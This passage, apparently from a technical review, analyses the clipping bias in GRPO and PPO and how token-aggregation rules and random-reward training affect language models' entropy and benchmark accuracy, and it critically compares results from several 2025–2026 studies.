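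Liu and colleagues proposed this as a partial explanation for why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers interpreted the growth as a sign of improved reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes both the length averaging and the standard-deviation scaling. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They also found length averaging in several popular PPO implementations that predate GRPO, and suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length.

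Giving every token in the group the same weight also has a drawback. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if wrong answers are longer, they contain more tokens and dominate the update, an effect it calls sign-length coupling. This is not a bias in the same sense, because episodic REINFORCE also adds up the scores of all tokens with equal weight, and its expected update is correct. Dividing by the group's own token count, as DAPO does, changes that only by making groups with long responses count for less. But when wrong answers are longer, the average weight per token becomes negative, and with reused samples this pushes the policy away from what it sampled.

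Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages separately over the tokens of all correct answers and the tokens of all wrong answers, then combines the two averages, weighting each by its number of answers. They compared the three rules over 500 training steps with groups of 16. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model | Training problems | Average per response | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
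|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Averaging over all tokens did worst in three of the four settings, even though it removes the preference for short successes and long failures. Huang and colleagues attribute its poor result on Qwen3-1.7B to the larger difference in length between that model's wrong and correct answers. Balanced Aggregation did best in three settings, but it does not solve the shared-prefix problem. In the example with one correct and one wrong rollout, each average covers a single response, and the opening token still gets a net weight of +0.0075.

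## Clipping in PPO and GRPO

Group centring makes the weights in a group add up to zero. Clipping then removes some of the updates, depending partly on the sign of their weights. The remaining updates may not balance, so GRPO can have a non-zero expected update even when the rewards are random.

### The clipped objective

Let π_old be the policy that sampled a token a, and let ρ = π(a)/π_old(a) be the token's importance ratio. The token contributes this amount to the objective that PPO and GRPO maximise:

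min(ρw, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · w)

Here w is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearer limit. The original PPO and GRPO use the same value for ε_low and ε_high, often 0.2. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) separates the expression by the sign of the advantage:

if w > 0: w · min(ρ, 1 + ε_high)

if w < 0: w · max(ρ, 1 − ε_low)

Each expression is constant past its limit, so its gradient there is zero. Elsewhere the gradient is ρw ∇ log π(a), the score multiplied by the ratio ρ and the weight w.

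| Importance ratio | Update if w > 0 | Update if w < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε_low | ρw × score | None |
| Inside the band | ρw × score | ρw × score |
| Above 1 + ε_high | None | ρw × score |

Clipping is therefore one-sided. It stops an update only if the ratio has already passed the limit in the direction the update would push it.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it, and both clipping limits are 0.2. If the token's weight is positive, clipping stops that weight from raising the probability further once it exceeds 0.12, but does not bring it back down to 0.12. If updates on other tokens have lowered the probability to 0.07, the positive weight still raises it.

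A negative weight stops having an effect once the probability falls below 0.08, but the penalty has no limit as the probability rises. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives the example of a token with a weight of −1 whose probability has grown to five times its original value. PPO and GRPO apply five times the usual penalty to this token, so a single such token can dominate an update.

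On the first update after sampling, π and π_old are the same policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing, as long as the same software computes both probabilities. Clipping can have an effect only if training takes several updates per batch. Shao and colleagues generated 1,024 responses at a time and split them into eight minibatches of 128, so clipping could affect seven of every eight updates. The earlier minibatches changed the shared network weights, so a response in the last minibatch could have ratios far from 1 before its first use in training.

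### The average update under random rewards

Shao and colleagues worked out the expected effect of clipping when the weight w is independent of the response and averages zero. Let μ be the probability that w is positive multiplied by its average value when positive. Positive weights contribute μ to the average, and negative weights contribute −μ. If w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is 0.5.

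Without clipping, the expected gradient is the average weight times the average of ∇ρ, which is zero even on samples from an older policy.

With clipping, the average contribution of a token depends on its ratio:

+μ∇ρ if ρ < 1 − ε_low

0 if ρ is inside the band

−μ∇ρ if ρ > 1 + ε_high

When the ratio is above the band, clipping removes updates with positive weights and leaves those with negative weights. Below the band, it does the reverse. In both cases, the average update moves the ratio back towards the band. This is a true bias rather than drift, and Shao and colleagues call it the clipping bias.

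When a sample is clipped, only other samples of the same token that happened to get a weight of the opposite sign can move that token's probability back.

The derivation assumes that the weight is independent of the ratio, which is reasonable when training uses each response once. If training reuses responses over several passes, a token's ratio may be above the band because its own positive weight raised it on an earlier pass. Clipping then prevents further increases, but there may be no samples of that token with negative weight to reverse the earlier one.

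The bias arises because clipping is one-sided. A rule that dropped every token outside the band, regardless of the sign of its weight, would remove both positive and negative updates, and the average update under random rewards would stay at zero. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) analyses an estimator with this two-sided rule, so its results do not cover the bias that Shao and colleagues derived.

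### A common token and a rare one

Shao and colleagues argue that the clipping bias favours tokens that were already likely. Their example compares a token with probability 0.85 and one with probability 0.02, with both limits at 0.2. The last two columns of the table give the change in each token's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), needed to reach each limit.

| Probability when sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit | Change to reach lower | Change to reach upper |
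|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | −0.98 | Impossible |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | −0.23 | +0.19 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the common token never reaches its upper limit and the bias never lowers its probability. The rare token reaches its upper limit after its probability rises by only 0.004. Shao and colleagues conclude that the bias raises the common token's probability on net while the rare token's cannot rise much, so the policy concentrates on tokens that were already likely.

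The conclusion does not follow from these numbers alone. The bias on the common token is never negative, but it is zero as long as the token's probability stays above 0.68, so it may never be positive. If the probability falls below 0.68, the bias helps raise it again but stops once it is back at 0.68, so the bias cannot lift it above 0.85.

The common token's probability can still rise indirectly when the bias lowers the probabilities of rare tokens, because the probabilities add up to 1. But the bias also raises the probabilities of rare tokens that have fallen below their lower limits, which lowers the common token's probability. The net change depends on which effect is larger.

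A policy with two tokens shows how they compare. The model samples the common token with probability 0.98 and the rare one with probability 0.02, and each weight is +1 or −1 at random. Since sampling, an earlier minibatch has moved the rare token's probability up or down by 0.005.

| Rare token now | Ratio | Updates that clipping removes | Average change in the rare token's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
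| 0.025 | 1.25 | Positive | −0.0244η |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | Negative | +0.0148η |

After equal movements up and down, the push against the risen token is 1.65 times as strong as the push in favour of the fallen one, because the update includes the ratio as a factor. The upper limit is also easier to reach than the lower one. If the rare token's log-odds rise by 0.2, its probability becomes 0.0243, which is above the upper limit. If they fall by 0.2, it becomes 0.0164, which is still above the lower limit.

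With equal limits, upper clipping affects rare tokens more often and more strongly than lower clipping does, so the common token gains probability on average. A tight enough lower limit would reverse this.

Shao and colleagues also tracked the average probability of sampled tokens while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. The average rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. In June 2025 they called the link between clipping and random-reward training a conjecture. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they state that clipping bias can amplify behaviours learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues dispute a separate claim, that clipping bias explains the accuracy gains from random rewards.

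### Why the shape of the policy matters

Park and colleagues give a more general account of the direction, based on entropy. If an update raises the logit of token a by a small amount d, entropy changes by approximately

−d · π(a) · (log π(a) + H)

where H is the current entropy. The bracket is negative when π(a) is below exp(−H), so raising the logit of such a token raises entropy, and lowering it lowers entropy. For the policy with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, exp(−H) is about 0.91. The rare token is far below this threshold and the common one is above it.

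If only rare tokens leave the band, upper clipping lowers entropy and lower clipping raises it, relative to training without clipping. Upper clipping removes positive updates to rare tokens whose probability has already risen, and those updates would have raised entropy. Lower clipping removes negative updates to rare tokens whose probability has already fallen, and those would have lowered entropy.

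The two effects would reverse if common tokens were the ones leaving the band. This cannot happen at the upper limit when one token has a probability above 0.833, because with ε_high at 0.2 that token cannot reach the limit.

Park and colleagues proved that the signs hold when one token has a probability of at least 1 − δ₀, where δ₀ depends on the learning rate, the clipping limits and the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the probability must be at least 98.7%. They also measured the probability of the most likely token at each position in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's responses while training it on GSM8K. The table gives the share of positions at which that probability reached each level.

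| Training steps | At least 70% | At least 90% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

The condition therefore holds at most positions, and more often as training continues, though it holds less widely in some models. Before any such training, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 84% of positions for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on GSM8K, but at 50% of positions for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

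The theorem covers only the policy after one update on a single sample, and only when that sample was the dominant token. If each token has its own logit and the step is small, such an update keeps every ratio inside the clipping band, so both clipping effects are exactly zero. The theorem rules out effects in the wrong direction, but it does not show that clipping happens often enough to matter.

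Park and colleagues tested a policy without a dominant token by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B random weights, which makes its predictions almost uniform. They trained it on random rewards for 30 passes through the data. Clipping almost never occurred with the usual limits of 0.2, so they tightened the limits to 0.02. Entropy then varied by only about 0.00005 over a run, whichever limits were active.

This agrees with the formula, in which the bracket is zero for every token of a uniform policy. But it is weak evidence about how token probabilities change. Entropy is at its maximum for a uniform policy, so small changes to the policy barely affect it, and it would stay almost constant even if clipping favoured some tokens.

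### Measured effects of each limit

With a pretrained model, Park and colleagues found clear effects in both directions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with coin-flip rewards, taking 16 updates per batch, and averaged three runs for each setting. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper one dominated and entropy fell. It also fell when they

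- trained small Llama and OLMo models;
- gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 30% or 70%;
- drew the rewards from a normal distribution.

These runs compare whole training histories, in which an early difference can affect everything that follows. Park and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment that isolated a single update. They took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B from nine points in ordinary training with real rewards, and used two batches of responses for each. After one shared update, they copied the network, the AdamW optimiser state and the data order, then made the next update in four ways: without clipping, with only the lower limit, with only the upper limit, and with both. The table shows how each limit changed entropy, in thousandths.

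| Limit | Effect with the other limit off | Effect with the other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Upper | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Together, the two limits lowered entropy by 0.00094 compared with no clipping. The experiment used nearly 400,000 response tokens and a full network with shared parameters, so the directions of these effects do not depend on the theorem's simplified policy. The effects are small, but they come from only the second update on a batch, when the ratios have had little time to change.

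Clipping also affects how many problems a model can solve. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with real rewards, three times with each setting. The first five columns give pass@32, and the last gives average accuracy on a single attempt.

| Active limits | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 26.3 | 22.8 | 88.3 | 76.4 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
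| Lower only | 38.2 | 29.1 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Upper only | 24.9 | 20.6 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 50.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 by 5 points without changing single-attempt accuracy much, as expected if upper clipping removes rare but useful solutions. The pass@32 gain is about 2.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, which is fairly good evidence for three runs.

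The 3.3-point loss from removing the lower limit is about one standard error. Most of the loss comes from MATH500, where the three runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 14.4 points) that one bad run could explain the drop.

Removing the upper clipping limit made entropy rise under random rewards, but entropy still fell under real rewards. Real rewards lower entropy on their own because they make wrong answers less likely. The loss of variety therefore comes partly from clipping and partly from the rewards.

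### When steps are too small for clipping

*Rate or Fate?*, by contrast, finds that clipping has no leading-order effect when the learning rate is much smaller than the clipping limits. Its analysis is mean-field, meaning that it follows the policy's average path and ignores sampling noise. As the steps shrink, every probability ratio approaches 1, and below a certain step size no ratio reaches a clipping limit, so nothing is clipped.

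The argument is correct under its assumption, but the assumption must hold for the total change across all updates on a batch, not just for one update. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit when its log-odds have risen by 0.19. Fifteen updates that each add 0.0125 are enough, so a run with 16 updates per batch can reach the limit. In Park and colleagues' matched experiment, clipping had an effect, which shows that ratios left the band after a single update.

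The argument is even weaker when rewards are random, because the leading-order term is then zero with or without clipping. The policy's path depends entirely on smaller terms, so a result about the leading-order term does not establish whether clipping matters.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every token's ratio stays within the clipping band, the new entropy at a given position is between (1 − ε_low) and (1 + ε_high) times the old entropy. If both ε values are 0.2, a batch can change entropy by at most 20%. Ten batches could still reduce it to 11% of its starting value, so the bound does not rule out a rapid collapse. The bound also assumes that ratios stay in the band. Clipping does not guarantee this, because it only removes gradients from sampled tokens whose ratios have already left the band.

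*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* bounds the difference between a clipped gradient on reused samples and the gradient at the policy that generated them. The bound has three parts. The first grows with the distance the parameters have moved. The second grows with the change in the ratio until it reaches the clipping limit. The third is a fixed amount that applies only to samples outside the clipping band, where it replaces further growth in the second.

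Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, used the one-sided rule and also included the errors of a learned value function. Their bound on how close PPO comes to a point where the true gradient vanishes contains a clipping term proportional to

κ(1 + 1/ε)²

where κ is the largest average KL divergence that training allows between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. Halving κ halves the term. Widening the limits from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces it by nearly half, from 36κ to 19κ in the same units, because fewer samples reach the limits. The theorem requires a minimum probability for every relevant action and does not cover unrestricted neural networks. Like the other bound on the gradient, it limits the size of the error without giving its direction, so it cannot tell whether common tokens gain.

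### Momentum past the limit

A token's ratio can keep moving after clipping has removed its gradient. Adam and AdamW update the parameters with momentum, a running average of past gradients. Fontana and colleagues proved that momentum carries the parameters further into the clipped region after the gradient from the advantage has dropped to zero.

With the usual setting, 90% of the running average carries over from one update to the next. Suppose a token's gradient has been steady for some time and then drops to zero at the clipping limit. If nothing else changes, the next four updates are about 90%, 81%, 73% and 66% as large as the last full update, and together they add about 3.1 times its size.

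If a batch contains other samples of the same token with the opposite advantage sign, clipping leaves their updates intact, and these can correct the policy before the model generates new data. Fontana and colleagues' conclusion that the policy cannot correct itself until then is too strong in this case. Momentum carries tokens past both clipping limits and does not by itself favour common tokens. But it keeps tokens outside the limits for longer, where clipping removes updates of one sign, so it can enlarge the clipping bias.

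### Raising the upper limit

The simplest remedy is to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. DAPO does this by setting ε_high above ε_low, a change known as clip-higher. If ε_high rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a token sampled at probability 0.02 can reach 0.026 instead of 0.024 before clipping takes effect. A token at 0.85 is unaffected because its upper limit was already above 1. Park and colleagues report that clip-higher reduced entropy collapse in DAPO's experiments and that many later projects adopted it. A higher upper limit also preserved more entropy in Xiong and colleagues' runs on a Llama model.

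Park and colleagues tested 15 combinations of clipping limits on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the upper limit ε_high between 0.2 and 0.3 and the lower limit ε_low between 0.1 and 0.3. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 on GSM8K but showed no clear relationship with average accuracy. The lower limit was as influential as the upper one. With ε_low at 0.1, entropy grew out of control at all three upper limits, while at 0.15 it did not.

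Clip-higher weakens the entropy-lowering effect of upper clipping but leaves the entropy-raising effect of lower clipping in place, so it does not make the estimator neutral. Entropy rose in the random-reward runs that had no upper limit. The two effects can offset each other for a particular model, but the right balance depends on how often tokens reach each limit.

### Clipping the weight instead of the update

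CISPO, introduced with the language model MiniMax-M1, caps the importance ratio, treats the capped value as a constant, and multiplies it by the advantage and the score. So a token whose ratio has passed the cap still contributes to learning, but with a limited weight.

Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.5, and every limit and cap is 1.2. The table gives the number that multiplies the score under each rule. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* proposes the two-sided rule in the last row, which limits the ratio from above and below whether the advantage is positive or negative.

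| Rule | w = +1 | w = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| No upper limit | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| CISPO | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Limits on both signs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under random rewards, CISPO and the two-sided rule remove the clipping bias, because neither treats the two signs differently. (The two-sided rule allows separate limits for each sign, and the cancellation requires them to be equal.)

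With real rewards, CISPO lets the probability of a rare token that contributed to a correct answer keep rising throughout the batch, which helps preserve unusual solutions. Because CISPO doesn't cut off this increase, the probability of a token that got a positive weight by luck can also rise further than PPO would allow.

The two-sided rule removes the penalty on a token with a ratio of 5 and a negative weight, so that the token can't dominate an update. It does this even though the token's probability has grown fivefold and its sample did worse than average. The older dual-clip version of PPO, which adds a limit at a ratio of 3, would also remove this penalty.

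### Changing the ratio for positive advantages

ASPO (Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) addresses an imbalance inside the band. The update is the ratio ρ times the weight w times the score, so a token with a positive weight gets a larger push if its probability has already risen. If two tokens both have a weight of +1, one with a ratio of 1.15 gets a push of 1.15, while one with a ratio of 0.85 gets a push of 0.85. For negative weights, the same factor stabilises the update, because the penalty shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

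ASPO replaces the ratio with its reciprocal when the advantage is positive. Tokens with ratios of 1.15 and 0.85 then get weights of 0.87 and 1.18, so the token whose probability has fallen now gets the larger weight.

This remedy has a cost. Inverting the ratio for one sign undoes its correction for old samples, so the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. Under random rewards, a token with ratio ρ inside the band gets an average weight of

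μ(1/ρ − ρ)

The average is −0.19μ at a ratio of 1.1 and +0.21μ at 0.9. Ordinary clipping leaves it at zero in this range, while ASPO's inverted ratio pulls every token back towards its old probability. This pull opposes recent changes in either direction, so it does not specifically favour tokens that were already common. Slightly lowering the baseline on old samples has a similar effect, since it also draws the policy back towards the one that generated them.

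### Using each batch once

Taking a single update per batch avoids clipping altogether. Fontana and colleagues point out that GRPO-style methods still converge in this setting and suggest that clipping may be unnecessary. However, training then requires generating more responses for the same number of updates. In Shao and colleagues' setup, taking one update per batch of 1,024 responses gave an eighth as many updates from the same number of responses. Park and colleagues note that plain REINFORCE, which also has no clipping bias, is usually less stable and learns less from each sample.

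## Random rewards as a test of the estimator

A random reward does not depend on the action, so an unbiased estimator's expected update under it is zero. Researchers can therefore test a training method by training a model on random rewards several times with different seeds. If some behaviour becomes more common on average across the runs, the reward cannot be the cause.

If a model's accuracy improves after training on random rewards, the algorithm may be the cause, as when clipping gives GRPO a non-zero expected update. But unbiased noise can also raise average accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and noise moves the logit gap between the right and wrong answers up or down by 1 with equal probability. Its accuracy becomes 40.5% or 8.4%, which averages 24.4%. On a question it answers correctly 80% of the time, the same noise lowers average accuracy to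 75.6%. The evaluation can also create an apparent gain, for example if the untrained model loses marks for the way it formats its answers and almost any training fixes this.

### Coin-flip rewards on mathematics problems

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 64 mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

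| A response earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matched a common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin came up heads | +21.4 |
| it put an answer in a box | +13.8 |

The standard error of a single score on 500 questions is about 2 points, so the choice of test questions cannot account for a gain of 21.4 points.

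Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though after different delays. With a probability of 0, nothing changed, because group centring made every weight zero. The constant rewards in the translation experiments had a large effect partly because no baseline cancelled them.

The result for a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising, because only about 1.6% of groups, or roughly one of the 64 in each step, contain a reward of 1. In such a group, one arbitrary response has a weight of +3.87 and the other 15 have −0.26. All the other groups contribute nothing. An adaptive optimiser enlarges small gradients, which may be why so few groups were enough to have an effect.

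Random rewards did not help the Llama and OLMo models, and some of them got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the smaller models in its family, began to improve only after about 100 steps. Any bias in GRPO would act on all these models, so whether it raises accuracy must depend on the model.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python programs and make up their output. On MATH-500, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually from 65% to as much as 95.6%.

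If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%. That is about 10 of the 21.4 points gained, so the model must also have improved in other ways. One possibility is that it repeated itself less, since Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves and rewarding them only for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

A test without any training supports the link between code and accuracy. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, from 41.6% to 22.2%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model already used code in 98% of its answers. Only 21% of these were correct, compared with 40% of its other answers, so strengthening that habit would not improve its accuracy.

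With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code first rose sharply, then fell to 47% of answers by step 150 as its answers in ordinary language improved. Random and true rewards produced similar gains on the benchmark but moved the model's style of reasoning in opposite directions.

If code use starts at 65%, sampling noise alone should slightly lower its average share. A rise across many seeds would therefore point to a bias in the estimator, but a rise in one run could be random drift.

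### How much the prompt matters

The model's score before training, 49.4%, depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the same model with five prompts and recorded how often a program could extract an answer from its response.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers the program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
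| From the Sober Reasoning project | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder prompt was lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that typesetters use to fill a page. The researchers' post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that it raised accuracy by 19.4 points without any training. The model trained with coin-flip rewards reached 70.8%, only two points higher than the untrained model with the placeholder. Readable formatting explains at most part of the variation in accuracy between prompts, since the prompt with the most readable answers did not have the highest accuracy.

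Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one, and found that most understated the accuracy of the untrained model. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did in a standard evaluation. If the untrained model started at 63.2%, the gain from coin-flip rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 7.6. But the trained model might also do better with the other prompt, so a fair test would evaluate both models with each prompt.

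### Three ways to remove clipping

To test whether the clipping bias caused the gains, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways:

- They deleted the clipping rule from the training code.
- They enlarged the minibatch from 128 responses to 1,024, so that each batch produced only one update.
- They generated only 128 responses at a time, which also gave one update per batch.

Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch. Across several seeds, random rewards consistently improved accuracy when clipping was active, but none of the three versions without clipping improved clearly on average.

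However, the two versions with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates over the same number of training steps. If the updates are random and similar in size, this reduces the typical distance the policy moves from its starting point by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Accuracy may have stayed within a narrow range in these runs only because the policy had not moved far.

Deleting the clipping rule is the better comparison because it kept the number of updates the same. However, results varied greatly between those runs, and some reached high accuracy by chance. An average over a few runs is therefore imprecise, and the experiment is weaker evidence for the clipping explanation than the agreement of its three tests suggests.

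### Flat runs and a two-armed bandit

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as its baseline. REBEL fits the policy by regression, so that changes in the log-probabilities of two responses reflect the difference between their rewards. It approximates the natural gradient. RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under true rewards. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one seed but lowered it with another.

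Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation. But opposite results from different seeds look more like drift than bias, and scaling by the standard deviation enlarges drift.

RLOO runs can drift too, so their accuracy stays flat only if the accumulated changes are small or do not affect it. According to Chen and colleagues, these experiments used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate, half their batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The lower learning rate makes accuracy more likely to stay flat with any algorithm. If all four algorithms shared these settings, however, it does not explain why accuracy changed with PPO and GRPO but not with the other two.

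A bandit with two actions, or "arms", of equal expected reward gives better evidence of a bias. Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO tended to favour the arm that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. The REINFORCE runs are an important control because the more likely arm gains probability in most single updates even without bias. The result agrees with the calculation for a common and a rare token under clipping, but it does not show that the bias would make a language model more accurate.

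### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the coin-flip experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues, but got different results. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. Entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, and accuracy could improve in either case.

The clipping limits were also tightened from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones reached about 70% at every limit. If clipping were the main source of the gains, removing it should have made gains rare.

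The reason for the conflict is unclear. Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompt matters, because their prompt told the model to put its answer in a box and the one used by Shao and colleagues did not. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official prompt, which contains that instruction. Since accuracy without clipping varied so much between seeds, chance may explain part of the disagreement.

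In Chen and colleagues' runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%, yet it determined whether entropy rose or fell.

### Comparing the size of the clipping term

Chen and colleagues also use a calculation to argue that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal. They split the training objective into a raw term, which adds up each token's importance ratio times its advantage, and a correction for upper clipping. With their settings, the raw term's average absolute value is at least 17 times the correction's.

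This comparison uses magnitudes, but bias depends on the average of signed values. Under random rewards, the raw term is positive as often as negative and averages zero. Upper clipping acts only on positive advantages, so its correction always has the same sign and does not average zero. The formula does not show this difference because it also applies the correction to negative advantages, which upper clipping does not affect.

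A small steady change can outweigh much larger random ones over a long run. Suppose each update moves some quantity by +17 or −17 at random and also adds 1. After n updates, the random part is typically about 17√n and the steady part is n, so the two are equal after 289 updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates, after which the steady part is 2,400 and the random part is typically about 830.

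The example assumes that the steady push always points the same way, but clipping pulls each token back towards its own band and may not favour the same behaviour throughout a run. The factor of 17 is only a lower bound, and if the true factor were 100, the steady part would need 10,000 updates to catch up. Both terms are also values of the objective, whereas training follows gradients. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether clipping matters, and the runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that the gains do not depend on it.

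### Stronger models and reward misalignment

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, stronger models were more likely to gain from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. On harder training problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving, while the distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training.

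The researchers explain this by reward misalignment, the credit that correct responses lose when a coin assigns the rewards. Suppose n of a group's G responses are correct. With true rewards, the centred rewards of the correct responses add up to n(1 − n/G). With coin flips, the loss relative to this total has the following mean and variance:

mean loss = n(G − n)/G

variance = n(G − n)/(4G)

For groups of 16, these formulas give:

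| Correct responses | Total with true rewards | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

A model with 14 correct responses has a smaller mean loss than one with eight, and its total varies less. This fits the smoother training curves of strong models. But the mean loss equals the entire total however strong the model is, so correct responses receive no net credit on average. The account can explain why random rewards do less damage to a strong model's learning signal, but not why they improve the model. The formulas are also symmetric, so a model with two correct responses has the same mean loss and variance as one with 14.

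Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, a larger share of the loss comes from groups where the coin flips don't reward correct responses more often than wrong ones. This changes the composition of the loss, but correct answers still get no credit on average. The observed gains must come from something else, such as drift in a model that random changes can easily improve.

### Identical responses and rewards, different models

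In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints (copies saved during development) of one OLMo-2 model on identical data to separate the effect of response quality from that of the model learning from the responses. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining on general text, and the later one had seen another five billion tokens of more carefully selected material.

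Each checkpoint generated a set of responses. Both checkpoints then trained on each set, with the same random rewards attached to the responses. Each of the four combinations of checkpoint and response set had 16 runs of 500 updates. The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
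| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

When both checkpoints were trained on the later checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The responses and rewards were identical, so reward misalignment can't explain the difference. The responses also stayed fixed during training, so the models could gain without sampling more and more of what they had just reinforced.

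The result for the later checkpoint on the earlier one's responses is much less secure. Its best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. On its own responses, the later checkpoint's mean gain would still be about 11.7 points without the best run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used a somewhat later checkpoint and replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. They ran 32 seeds of each of two versions. In one, the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. In the other, the whole prompt was random. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout every run.

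The best of 32 runs is weak evidence about the average effect, but the difference in spread is informative. When told to solve a mathematics problem, the model probably writes something like a solution, and random updates to that behaviour carry over to real problems through the shared weights. Updates to its responses to meaningless text affect mathematics much less. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

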